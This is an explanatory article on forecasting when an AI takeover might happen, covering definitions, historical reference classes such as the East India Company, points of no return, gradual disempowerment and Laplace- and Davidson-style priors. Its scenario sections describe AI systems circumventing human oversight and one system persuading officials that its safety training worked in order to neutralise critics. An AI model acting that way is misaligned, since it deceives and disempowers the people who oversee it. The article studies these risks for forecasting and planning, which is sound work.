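# How to date an AI takeover: historical base rates and reference classes

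## What a forecast of the date of AI takeover is made of

An AI takeover is a transition after which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than humans, determine the major outcomes of human affairs. Researchers, professional forecasters and amateurs try to estimate how likely a takeover is and when it might come. Because none has ever occurred, some of them use other historical cases: how long industrialisation took, how colonial powers came to rule other peoples, how often soldiers overthrow governments, and how other animals fared once humans arrived. What these cases can contribute depends on which event the forecaster wants to date, and people often mean quite different events by "the date".

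### Takeover, AGI, disempowerment and extinction

Most published dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but the exact definition varies. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, requires systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher bar, requiring a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

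These choices can move a date by decades. In an expert survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines. AGI, however it is defined, is a level of ability, and reaching it would not by itself take power away from anyone.

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the future, with or without deaths. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and build decent lives. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.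 This third form is closest to takeover as defined above.

Bales himself uses "takeover" more narrowly, for AI systems that actively seize power. The broader definition also covers people delegating one decision after another until they can no longer follow or reverse what the systems do. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the International AI Safety Report treats this as "passive" loss of control, as opposed to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight.

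AI gaining power and humans losing it are separate events. Bales points out that the second needs its own argument, and that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, AI could disrupt human affairs so badly that people lose control even though no AI system has gained it.

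Extinction is the easiest of the four to define and probably the hardest to bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens* and distinguishes it from permanent disempowerment, which people might survive in material comfort. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so an argument that AI could cause even an unprecedented disaster does not show that it could kill everyone.

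An AI takeover could leave everyone alive. Humans could also go extinct without a takeover, if they used AI to build a weapon that killed everyone. A small group of people could use AI to seize power, which would disempower nearly everyone but still leave humans in charge. The probability of one of these events therefore cannot be used as the probability of another without adjustment.

### A textbook that took eight years

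The basic terms of forecasting from history are easiest to learn from a case unrelated to AI. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft of the textbook would take. The guesses ran from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that Fox said about 40 percent had never finished. Fox could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox said it was slightly below average.

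They carried on anyway. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

The other curriculum teams were a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the current one that their frequencies or durations are informative about it. The 40 percent was a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs within the class. Kahneman and his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky later called forecasting from such a class the "outside view". They called the team's first approach, reasoning from its own plan and its two finished chapters, the "inside view". A prior is the probability a forecaster starts with before weighing the specific evidence. Fox's figures gave a prior of 60 percent that the team would ever finish, and his rating of the team as "below average" was specific evidence that should have lowered it a little.

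The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose, for illustration, that out of a hundred such teams, twenty finish their book in each of the eighth, ninth and tenth years, and the other forty never finish. The hazard rate of finishing is zero for the first seven years, 20 out of 100 (20 percent) in the eighth, 20 out of the remaining 80 (25 percent) in the ninth, and 20 out of the remaining 60 (a third) in the tenth. It then returns to zero, because the only teams left are the forty that never finish.

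Suppose a forecaster knows only that 60 percent of teams finish within ten years, and assumes the same hazard every year. That hazard is about 9 percent, so the forecaster will expect about 47 of the hundred teams to finish within the first seven years. Fox recalled that none did. The forecaster's dates are badly wrong even though the base rate is right, because you can't work out how long something takes from how often it happens.

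Fox's survey was informal, and Kahneman calls the close match between forecast and outcome "surely a fluke". He claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a roughly correct forecast, and that the team's own guesses were far off.

### Three unknowns

Kahneman's team had already started its project when it made its forecast, an advantage that anyone trying to date an AI takeover lacks. A takeover forecaster has to estimate when AI capable of taking control will arrive, whether such AI will ever gain control, and how long that will take. Any date for a takeover combines all three estimates, even if the forecaster doesn't write the formula down.

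For the first unknown, forecasters usually borrow a date for AGI, which fits only loosely. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours criticizes the AGI definition on the forecasting site Metaculus for requiring robotics and for leaving out the ability to pursue long projects or reach new scientific insights. The omissions seem more serious for dating a takeover, since seizing control is presumably a long project. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability as only one of several conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by autonomous AI. Others include the access people give a system and the weakness of the safeguards around it, which tests of cognitive ability don't measure. AI capable of taking control might arrive before AGI or well after it.

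An AI takeover may never happen. Bales, who thinks the danger worth studying, guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably and that people will act to reduce the risk. A median date has to account for the chance that the event never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 for AGI assumes that most of its panel will come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the median would be later. If the chance that a takeover ever happens is below one half, there is no year by which it becomes more likely than not, and a "median date" can only mean a date that assumes it does happen.

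The third unknown is the delay between the arrival of AI capable of taking control and the takeover itself. It could last days or generations. People may lose their last chance to prevent a takeover some time before it happens, at what forecasters call the point of no return.

### Frequency, duration, share

A historical reference class usually provides only one of three quantities. Coups and inventions mostly show how often something happens, industrialisation and conquest mostly show how long it takes, and new species and large organisations mostly show what share of control changes hands.

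One reference class can supply both a frequency and a share. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of reference classes for the risk from superhuman AGI, uses the arrival of an unusually intelligent species to measure how often other species die out and what share of their resources the newcomer captures. It draws only a share from governments and corporations, and only the frequencies of extinction and social transformation from past inventions.

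A frequency is evidence about whether AI will gain control if the forecaster uses the right unit. Freitas-Groff separates the risk per year from the risk per event, such as the risk that a given invention carries over its whole lifetime. A 1 percent risk per event stays at 1 percent however long the invention lasts, while a constant 1 percent risk per year adds up to about 39 percent over fifty years.

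Historical durations are evidence about the delay. A list of successful conquests can show how long they took, but it can't show how often conquest succeeded unless someone has also listed the failures.

Shares are the easiest to misread. Freitas-Groff uses the word "takeover" for the share of resources otherwise available to humans that superhuman AI would end up controlling. He notes that this is broader than existential risk, since AI control of resources might even improve humanity's prospects. The expected share is 30 percent if AI systems are certain to hold 30 percent of all resources, and also if they have a 30 percent chance of holding everything and a 70 percent chance of holding nothing. Only the second case involves any risk of a complete takeover. For past inventions, Freitas-Groff uses the chance of a social transformation as an estimate of the share, and he concedes that this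 is quite a different way of thinking about it.

The remaining component is the date when capable AI arrives, and coups and conquests provide no evidence about it. Forecasters mostly estimate that date from expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power.

### Stand-ins for a case nobody has seen

Fox could recall teams that had done almost exactly what Kahneman's team was doing. Nobody can recall an AI takeover, so every class in this field is a stand-in. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that the outside view would be a much better guide to the next takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it) if people had lived through many earlier ones. He therefore rejects the common response that the lack of precedent leaves forecasters no choice but the outside view. He reserves the term "reference class" for large samples of closely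 similar cases, and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, much of the later material on conquests and extinct mammals is analogy, and it should not be trusted just because reference classes have worked well on problems like Kahneman's.

The opposite danger is treating the problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers habitually do this, as the curriculum team did. Even the team's expert on curricula had not thought to connect the record he knew with the forecast he was making. In a passage of the essay reproduced in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, he admits that he can think of nothing that sets the team apart favourably. People nearly always believe that their case is different, so that belief deserves suspicion when forecasters apply it to AI too.

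Freitas-Groff grants that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented" but still uses reference classes as a starting point to adjust from. That seems the right way to use them. Fox's figures needed only a small adjustment because his cases were so closely comparable, but the adjustment for AI may well be larger than the starting estimate.

### Why anyone wants a date

Some kinds of preparation take much longer than others. A research programme that needs fifteen years to mature is a poor choice for someone who expects a takeover in ten. A student choosing between a long doctorate and a job now faces the same problem, which is one reason 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reviews AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the AI company leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, governments would have to radically compress much of their preparation, or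 events would overtake it.

The same review advises planners to prepare for a range of futures rather than optimise around a single date, and to agree in advance on signs that should make them reconsider, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Freitas-Groff goes further and says that what ultimately matters is whether a preventable catastrophe happens, whatever the year. But he adds that nearer risks may matter more, because people may have a better chance of preventing distant ones.

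Even for someone who wants a single year, the parts of a forecast matter as much as the total. Two forecasters might both expect a takeover in 2045, but one thinks AI capable of it will arrive in 2030 and take fifteen years to take over, while the other thinks it will arrive in 2044 and take one. Governments may have years to watch dangerous systems at work and change course if the first forecaster is right, but if the second is right, nearly all the useful work has to happen before such a system exists.

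## Which event counts as the takeover

Two forecasters who both say 2045 may be dating different events. One may mean the year when AI systems visibly run the world, commanding the armed forces and giving orders people must obey. The other may mean the last year when anyone could have prevented this, which might pass unnoticed. A third, who expects no seizure of power, might mean the year when the share of important decisions made by humans falls below some threshold. Dates for the British conquest of India chosen on these different grounds lie up to a century apart.

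### Too late before it happens

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argues for dating the takeover to the point of no return, the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He reasons that people usually ask about the date because they want to know how long they have to act, and that time may run out long before AI is firmly in political control of the world.

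Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, developers have built a superhuman AGI and still keep it confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its developers intend). Rivals will soon build and release their own because there isn't time to convince them of the danger, and the only defence will be another unaligned AGI. The conquest might take years, but he considers the outcome settled before it begins.

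In the second example, which doesn't require a superhuman system, many weak, narrow AIs have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. The AIs make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power, though a movement that started earlier might have succeeded.

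In the third scenario, AI isn't good at much except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take a warning seriously. The point of no return comes before AGI, so a forecaster who dates it by adding a delay to the arrival of AGI would put it too late.

In a follow-up, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could push people past that point just by neutralising the opposition, without conquering anything. It might, for instance, persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. A single system costing a million dollars a day could do this as a political adviser, even though it would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. The point of no return could then come years before AI had any visible effect on economic growth,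 though he grants that it could also come years after.

The philosopher Toby Ord made much the same point earlier in 2020, in a podcast interview, *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). If an asteroid is on course to destroy civilisation, Ord's definition dates the existential catastrophe to the last day on which people could have launched a mission to deflect it or begun to stockpile enough food, not to the impact.

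The choice of event affects probabilities as well as dates. If the point of no return comes before AI visibly rules, the chance of passing it by 2050 is at least as high as the chance that AI visibly rules by 2050. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next hundred years. That figure can include futures in which, during those hundred years, people lose their last chance to prevent a disaster that comes later.

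### The ball and the net

Readers of Kokotajlo's post objected that no such day exists. One compared the problem to asking when it becomes impossible to stop a falling one-kilogram ball from hitting the ground, which can only be answered for a particular net. A ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb 49 kg·m/s can stop it only in the first five seconds, and a net twice as strong can stop it only in the first ten.

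The same reader argued that people have been losing influence over AI for as long as they could have had any. On this view, they lost some when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work for alignment. The date of a point of no return depends on which alternative courses of action one is willing to consider, whereas a visible takeover would have a definite date.

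Kokotajlo had already conceded in his post that people may lose control gradually over several years, and that the loss may have begun years ago. In reply to the objection, he added that he meant the date to be relative to a particular group and the influence it has now. Past losses therefore don't count, and the point of no return comes when the group has lost most of its current influence.

A forecaster can still use the idea of a point of no return, but has to name the group, its means and the size of the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that several governments acting together could cut the probability of a takeover by 20 percentage points if they started in 2027, by 12 if they started in 2030, by 4 in 2035 and by 1 in 2040. If "no return" means losing half of their present influence, they reach it soon after 2030. If it means losing nine-tenths, they reach it in the late 2030s. The figures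 would be different for a small research institute, and the dates probably would be too. The whole series is more useful to a planner than any single year, because it shows how much influence a group loses by waiting.

### Losing control without a seizure

Humans might also lose influence without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason may matter more, which is that these systems can't run without people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do to them.

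If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, the dependence ends. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Remedies in one area can also do harm in another. If a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people have an income again, but they now depend on the government and it no longer depends on them.

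The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people's share of economic and political influence shrinks even if they are richer than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could arrive during an economic boom, long before absolute disempowerment.

Nobody has to decide to hand over control. Chin and colleagues note that humanity as a whole has no central authority and no explicit objectives, so it can lose control through many small delegations, often sensible ones. A takeover of this kind would involve no act of surrender that could be dated.

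Kulveit and colleagues give no date themselves, but they quote an estimate from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 he gave a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points on humanity losing control between 2030 and 2040 and the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. These are personal estimates, but they separate the loss of control from extinction by roughly a decade.

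*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, gives the most direct reply, which is that people may stop earning wages but some of them will still own the capital. If AI does all the work, the income goes to those owners, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. Most people might lose their power this way, but a small elite would keep it, so this would not be an AI takeover. The notes rate scenarios in which every human loses power, even though researchers have solved alignment, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

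This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, though ownership is weaker protection than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocracy lost power to other people. For an AI takeover, owners would also have to become unable to direct what they own, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about how that would happen.

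In *Gradual disempowerment*, an online discussion of the paper, a critic likewise thought power was more likely to end up with a few humans, or with plainly misaligned AI systems, than to be lost by everyone in the way the paper describes. One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment without a takeover still seemed possible. The critic remained unconvinced and asked what would stop a politician from winning office by campaigning against mass starvation. The co-author had also argued that slow loss matters because it makes a takeover more likely. If so, gradual loss could lead to a sudden seizure and bring forward its point of no return.

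The critical notes also argue that a slow loss gives people time to understand it and respond. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar argument from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see themselves losing ground can organise and fight back, and their conflicts may change the course of events or reverse it. He adds that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, not only from the AI itself.

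If Jedlička is right, the share of decisions that humans determine won't fall smoothly. It might drop below one half, recover after a political backlash and then drop again, which would give a forecaster three crossings to choose from. Sienicki and Sienicki score human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong agency), and they call disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A low score in one year therefore doesn't establish a permanent loss, and to date one, the forecaster has to ask again when the point of no return comes.

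The date also depends on whether the share is of resources or of influence. Participants in the online discussion quote an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which unaligned AI holds 1 percent of the world's resources and humans hold 99 percent. The AI spends everything on influencing the long-term future, while humans spend a tenth of their resources on it. The AI therefore spends 1 unit and humans spend 9.9, which gives the AI about 9 percent of the influence. AI would reach 50 percent of resources and 50 percent of influence in very different years.

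### The East India Company in India

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with the East. The Company ruled nothing in India then. The Mughal emperors governed much of the subcontinent and let the Company trade on their terms. In the 1680s it tried to improve those terms by force and lost. In 1690 it had to beg the emperor Aurangzeb's pardon and pay a fine to go on trading.

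After Aurangzeb died in 1707, the Mughal empire broke up into regional states, and Bengal was among the richest. On 23 June 1757, at Plassey, Robert Clive led about 3,000 East India Company troops against a far larger army under the nawab, Bengal's ruler. Clive won largely because he had made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who held his men back and received the throne in return. Bengal still had a nawab and a court, but the Company had chosen him, and it replaced him three years later.

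His successor, Mir Qasim, turned against the Company and allied with the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor. The Company defeated all three at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. It could now pay a largely Indian army out of Indian taxes and use it to conquer more territory. It beat Mysore in 1799, took Delhi in 1803, broke the Maratha states by 1818 and annexed Punjab in 1849. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament ended Company rule, and the Crown governed India directly from 1858.

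Open, formal British rule over India began in 1858, the usual starting date for the British Raj. That is a poor date for the loss of Indian control, because power passed that year from one British institution to another. For Bengal alone, 1765 is a better date for visible control, and 1757 is better still if the criterion is who could appoint and remove the ruler. Outward signs of Mughal rule lasted much longer, with the East India Company issuing coins in the name of a Mughal emperor until 1835.

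The takeover has no single date if it is measured by share. The Company's share of territory and revenue grew for about a century after Plassey, and even under the Crown, Indian princes governed around two-fifths of the land under British supervision. A threshold of half the population would probably put the date in the early nineteenth century.

The point of no return is the hardest to date. It came later than Plassey, the popular answer, because Mir Qasim's coalition still had a real chance of reversing that result in 1764. Outside Bengal, the Company could be beaten for longer. The Marathas forced one of its armies to surrender at Wadgaon in 1779, and Mysore destroyed another force at Pollilur in 1780. If those two powers had kept up their alliance, they might have confined the Company to Bengal and a few ports. By 1818 no Indian state outside Punjab could still fight it on roughly equal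 terms. The last good chance for a united Indian resistance therefore probably came between 1780 and 1818. Someone who thinks Bengal's revenue made the later conquests inevitable would date the point of no return to 1765.

The answer also depends on whose chance to stop the East India Company is meant. The nawabs of Bengal had lost theirs by 1764, and Mysore lost its chance in 1799. The British Parliament could have ended Company rule at any time, and eventually did. The loss was not permanent, since India became independent in 1947, 190 years after Plassey.

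Kokotajlo places the point of no return for European dominance of the world even earlier, by 1700, because European powers already controlled the oceans and most of the Americas. India fits this badly, because in 1700 Aurangzeb's empire was near its greatest extent and the Company had apologized to him ten years earlier. Control of the oceans may have made some European conquests likely, but it hadn't determined who would rule Bengal. Kokotajlo calls the analogy with AI far from perfect and warns against relying on it heavily.

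Others have compared the Company with today's technology firms. According to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center, Allison Stanger sees a parallel between the Company's gradual colonisation of India and the rapid entry of the Department of Government Efficiency into American public life. She warns of subordination to unelected "digital sovereigns". These would presumably be people, so her comparison is about humans using technology to gain power over other humans.

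### What an observer could measure

Visible control is the easiest to check. An observer can ask who commands the armed forces, who can dismiss whom, and whose decision stands when humans and AI systems disagree. But the answers may come too late to be useful, and they may mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, much as the emperor's name stayed on the coins after he had lost power.

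Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political indicators of a gradual shift. The economic indicators include the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. The cultural indicators include how much of the widely consumed content people still create. The political indicators include how complex laws have become and whether voting still changes outcomes.

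Some of these figures would be hard to interpret. If a manager approves every recommendation an AI system makes, the records will show human decisions. Wages could be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for most of the transition to full automation, then collapse before it is complete.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies what it calls situational disempowerment in individual users' real interactions with language models. It treats the loss described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than this. The two could be connected. If teams of humans and AI do work that reflects human values less well but still outcompete humans working alone, such teams will do more and more of the important work. But counting troubling conversations isn't enough to measure how much control humanity has left.

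Nobody can measure a point of no return, because it depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently. If they don't try to regain control, nobody finds out whether they could have. If they try and fail, they may just have been unlucky or badly organised. Only a successful attempt would settle the question, by showing that the point had not yet come. Observers can still track particular options, such as a government's ability to shut down its most important AI systems without wrecking its own economy. Each option has a last date on which it would work, like Ord's deflection mission. But Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question, so nobody yet knows which options would be decisive.

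Hindsight helps because it shows which losses people never reversed. Nobody could have known that in 1757. A general had taken Bengal's throne by force only seventeen years earlier, and to many people there Plassey must have looked like another change of nawab.

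## From a record without takeovers to a yearly probability

Anyone estimating the chance of an AI takeover has only a record of years in which none took place. The usual way to get a probability from a record is to divide the number of times an event occurred by the number of times it could have occurred, which gives zero for a takeover. The result would be zero after three years or three thousand, so this method doesn't account for the length of the record.

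### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the reverse problem of how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100 percent, even after only three days. Laplace instead treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability p of a sunrise. He assumed that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

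The same assumptions work for an event that has never happened. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A forecaster who has seen n failures should therefore weight each possible value of p by (1 − p)^n. High values get little weight, because they would probably have produced a success by now. The weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

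∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/2 before any trials, 1/12 after ten failures and 1/72 after seventy. The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then dividing successes by trials.

Other starting assumptions are just as defensible. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, act like counts of imaginary successes and failures. After n real failures, the estimate is a/(a + b + n). Laplace's rule sets both parameters to 1. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that is also meant to represent ignorance, sets both to 0.5, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. The estimate is then 0.5/(n + 1), which after seventy failures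 is 1/142, about half of Laplace's figure.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried Laplace's rule on AGI and then rejected it. He counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. After 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020, the rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50 percent chance of AGI within the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

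The length of a trial matters much less once the record is long. After seventy years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is about 12 percent whether the forecaster counts in years or in months. The initial 50 percent still matters, though. It was much too high, since people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and it keeps the forecast too high even after seventy failures.

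### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's arithmetic but replaces its 50 percent first-trial probability. He calls his priors "semi-informative" because they use common sense and the history of technology but ignore what AI systems can do. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and whether AGI had arrived. The forecast depends on four inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the start date and the definition of a trial.

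The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. In the full report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates it from four historical classes. He puts the most trust in the class of ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was deliberately trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he allows for the failures he left out. His conservative estimate from this class is 1/300 a year, and his optimistic estimate is 1/50. He thinks anything below 1/3000 is hard to defend.

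Two of the other classes give upper limits. Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that Davidson assumes only two, which caps the yearly chance at about 1/130. For technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, he sets the cap at 1/100, because giving ten such projects a high chance each would mean expecting several revolutions a decade. The last class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data. An open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

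He settles on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. None of the reference classes contains a change in who holds power.

The number of virtual successes, v, determines how much each failure lowers the estimate. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n/v), where 1/N is the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule uses N = 2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior uses N = 2 and v = 0.5. A high v suits a coin known to be fair, since ten tails in a row should hardly change the estimate, while a low v suits one that might be heavily biased. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1 and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 far too large and the drop to 1/105 far too small, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

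With one virtual success the sums are easy. The chance of failing next year is 1 − 1/(N + n), or (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The year after, it is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). When a forecaster multiplies m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and what remains gives

chance of success within m more years = 1 − (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).

The 70 years from the Dartmouth workshop to 2026 have passed without an AI takeover. With an N of 300, the chance of one in the next ten years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6 percent. With Laplace's N of 2, it is 1 − 71/81, or about 12.3 percent.

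The seventy failures have lowered Davidson's yearly figure only from 1/300 to 1/370, while Laplace's has dropped from 1/2 to 1/72. In Davidson's framework, researchers' long failure to build AGI can justify lowering a very high forecast but not making a very low one, though sceptics sometimes cite it as evidence that AGI must be far away. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1 percent chance by 2036 must have thought from the outset that it would take many centuries.

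### Dates, effort and computation

The start date marks when failures begin to count. Failure before that date should reveal very little about the chance of success after it. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start date to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. With 1/50, the chance rises from 12 to 19 percent, because the later date leaves out 44 failures that would have lowered a high estimate.

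The Open Philanthropy report also tests a start date of 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. The chance by 2036 then drops to about 0.2 percent, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson considers that misleading, since a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a year does now. When he weights each year by world population, economic growth or a measure of technical progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast then goes back up to about 3 percent.

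Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in all the AI research done so far, instead of a calendar year. If AI research had grown 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930, this definition would give the same forecast as counting years. He estimates that it grew about 11 percent a year, so each year contains more trials, and the estimate for 2036 doubles from 4 to 8 percent. His third definition is a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to train a single AI system. That raises the estimate to 15 percent, partly because half the weight under this definition goes to versions with a late start date.

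To combine the definitions, he starts with 30 percent weight on each and 10 percent on AGI being impossible, then shifts weight away from versions in which AGI would probably have arrived by 2020. His central result is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. More cautious inputs give 1 and 5 percent for the same years, and more aggressive ones give 18 and 35 percent. He says he set the weights by intuition.

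Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives other dates from the same central curve. The chance of AGI reaches 10 percent only around 2044, and the median falls after 2100. The explainer also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent, apparently confusing it with his calendar-year result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would have made that result about 15 percent.

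### Could anyone have built AGI in 1957?

Some critics think the first-trial probability is meaningless. One argued, in an online discussion of the framework, that there was never a clear first trial, and that even if there had been, we could learn nothing about later trials from its chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked on it for centuries. The chance of inventing something is almost zero until the necessary science and materials exist, and then it rises steeply. A model with the same chance in every trial gets the direction of change wrong, because its estimate is highest at the start and falls from then on.

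Another participant replied that Thomas Edison found his filament by trying thousands of materials, each with a similar chance of working. The critic answered that Edison's search came after most of a century of work on electric lighting. Both seem right, because a constant chance per trial can describe the last stretch of an invention's history reasonably well, but not the whole of it.

Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic and that AGI was likelier in 1970 than in 1957, but he argues that this hardly matters for a forecast made decades later. In the Open Philanthropy report, he tests models in which researchers must solve several problems, either in any order or one after another. The yearly chance of AGI then starts near zero, rises, and later declines slowly. After about fifty years, these models agree with the simple model to within a factor of two. For example, the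 4.2 percent for 2036 becomes 5.4 percent if AGI requires two independent breakthroughs and 6.9 percent if it requires a hundred.

These figures go up because Davidson keeps the chance of success within the first hundred years at 25 percent in every version, so if less of that chance falls in the early years, more must fall later. Keeping that total fixed also explains some of the agreement between the models. The rest comes from assuming that nobody knows how many problems remain, so that there might be only one. If instead it were known in 2020 that exactly three independent problems remained, each unsolved since 1956, Laplace's rule would give each a 20 percent chance of being solved by 2036, and all three together a 0.8 percent chance.

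Davidson's reply is good enough for his question, which is what to believe about AGI before looking at any details. But the reply depends on the field being several decades old, which is a problem when forecasters apply the method to takeover.

### The 2021 figures in late 2026

By October 2026, no AI system had clearly met Davidson's definition of AGI, which also requires that the system cost no more than a human doing the same work. Within his framework, the years since 2020 count as more failures. With N at 300 and calendar-year trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2 percent at the end of 2020 and is 2.6 percent now. Davidson calculated in advance that his full central estimate would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

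So the forecast fell by almost half during years in which AI improved enormously. The fall follows from the method, because the isolated observer learns only whether AGI has arrived, not how close it is. Davidson warned that this made his near-term figures too high, since AI systems in 2021 were nowhere near human performance at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. That warning is much weaker now that AI systems do substantial parts of research and software projects under human direction, and the evidence he left out points towards earlier dates than it did when he wrote.

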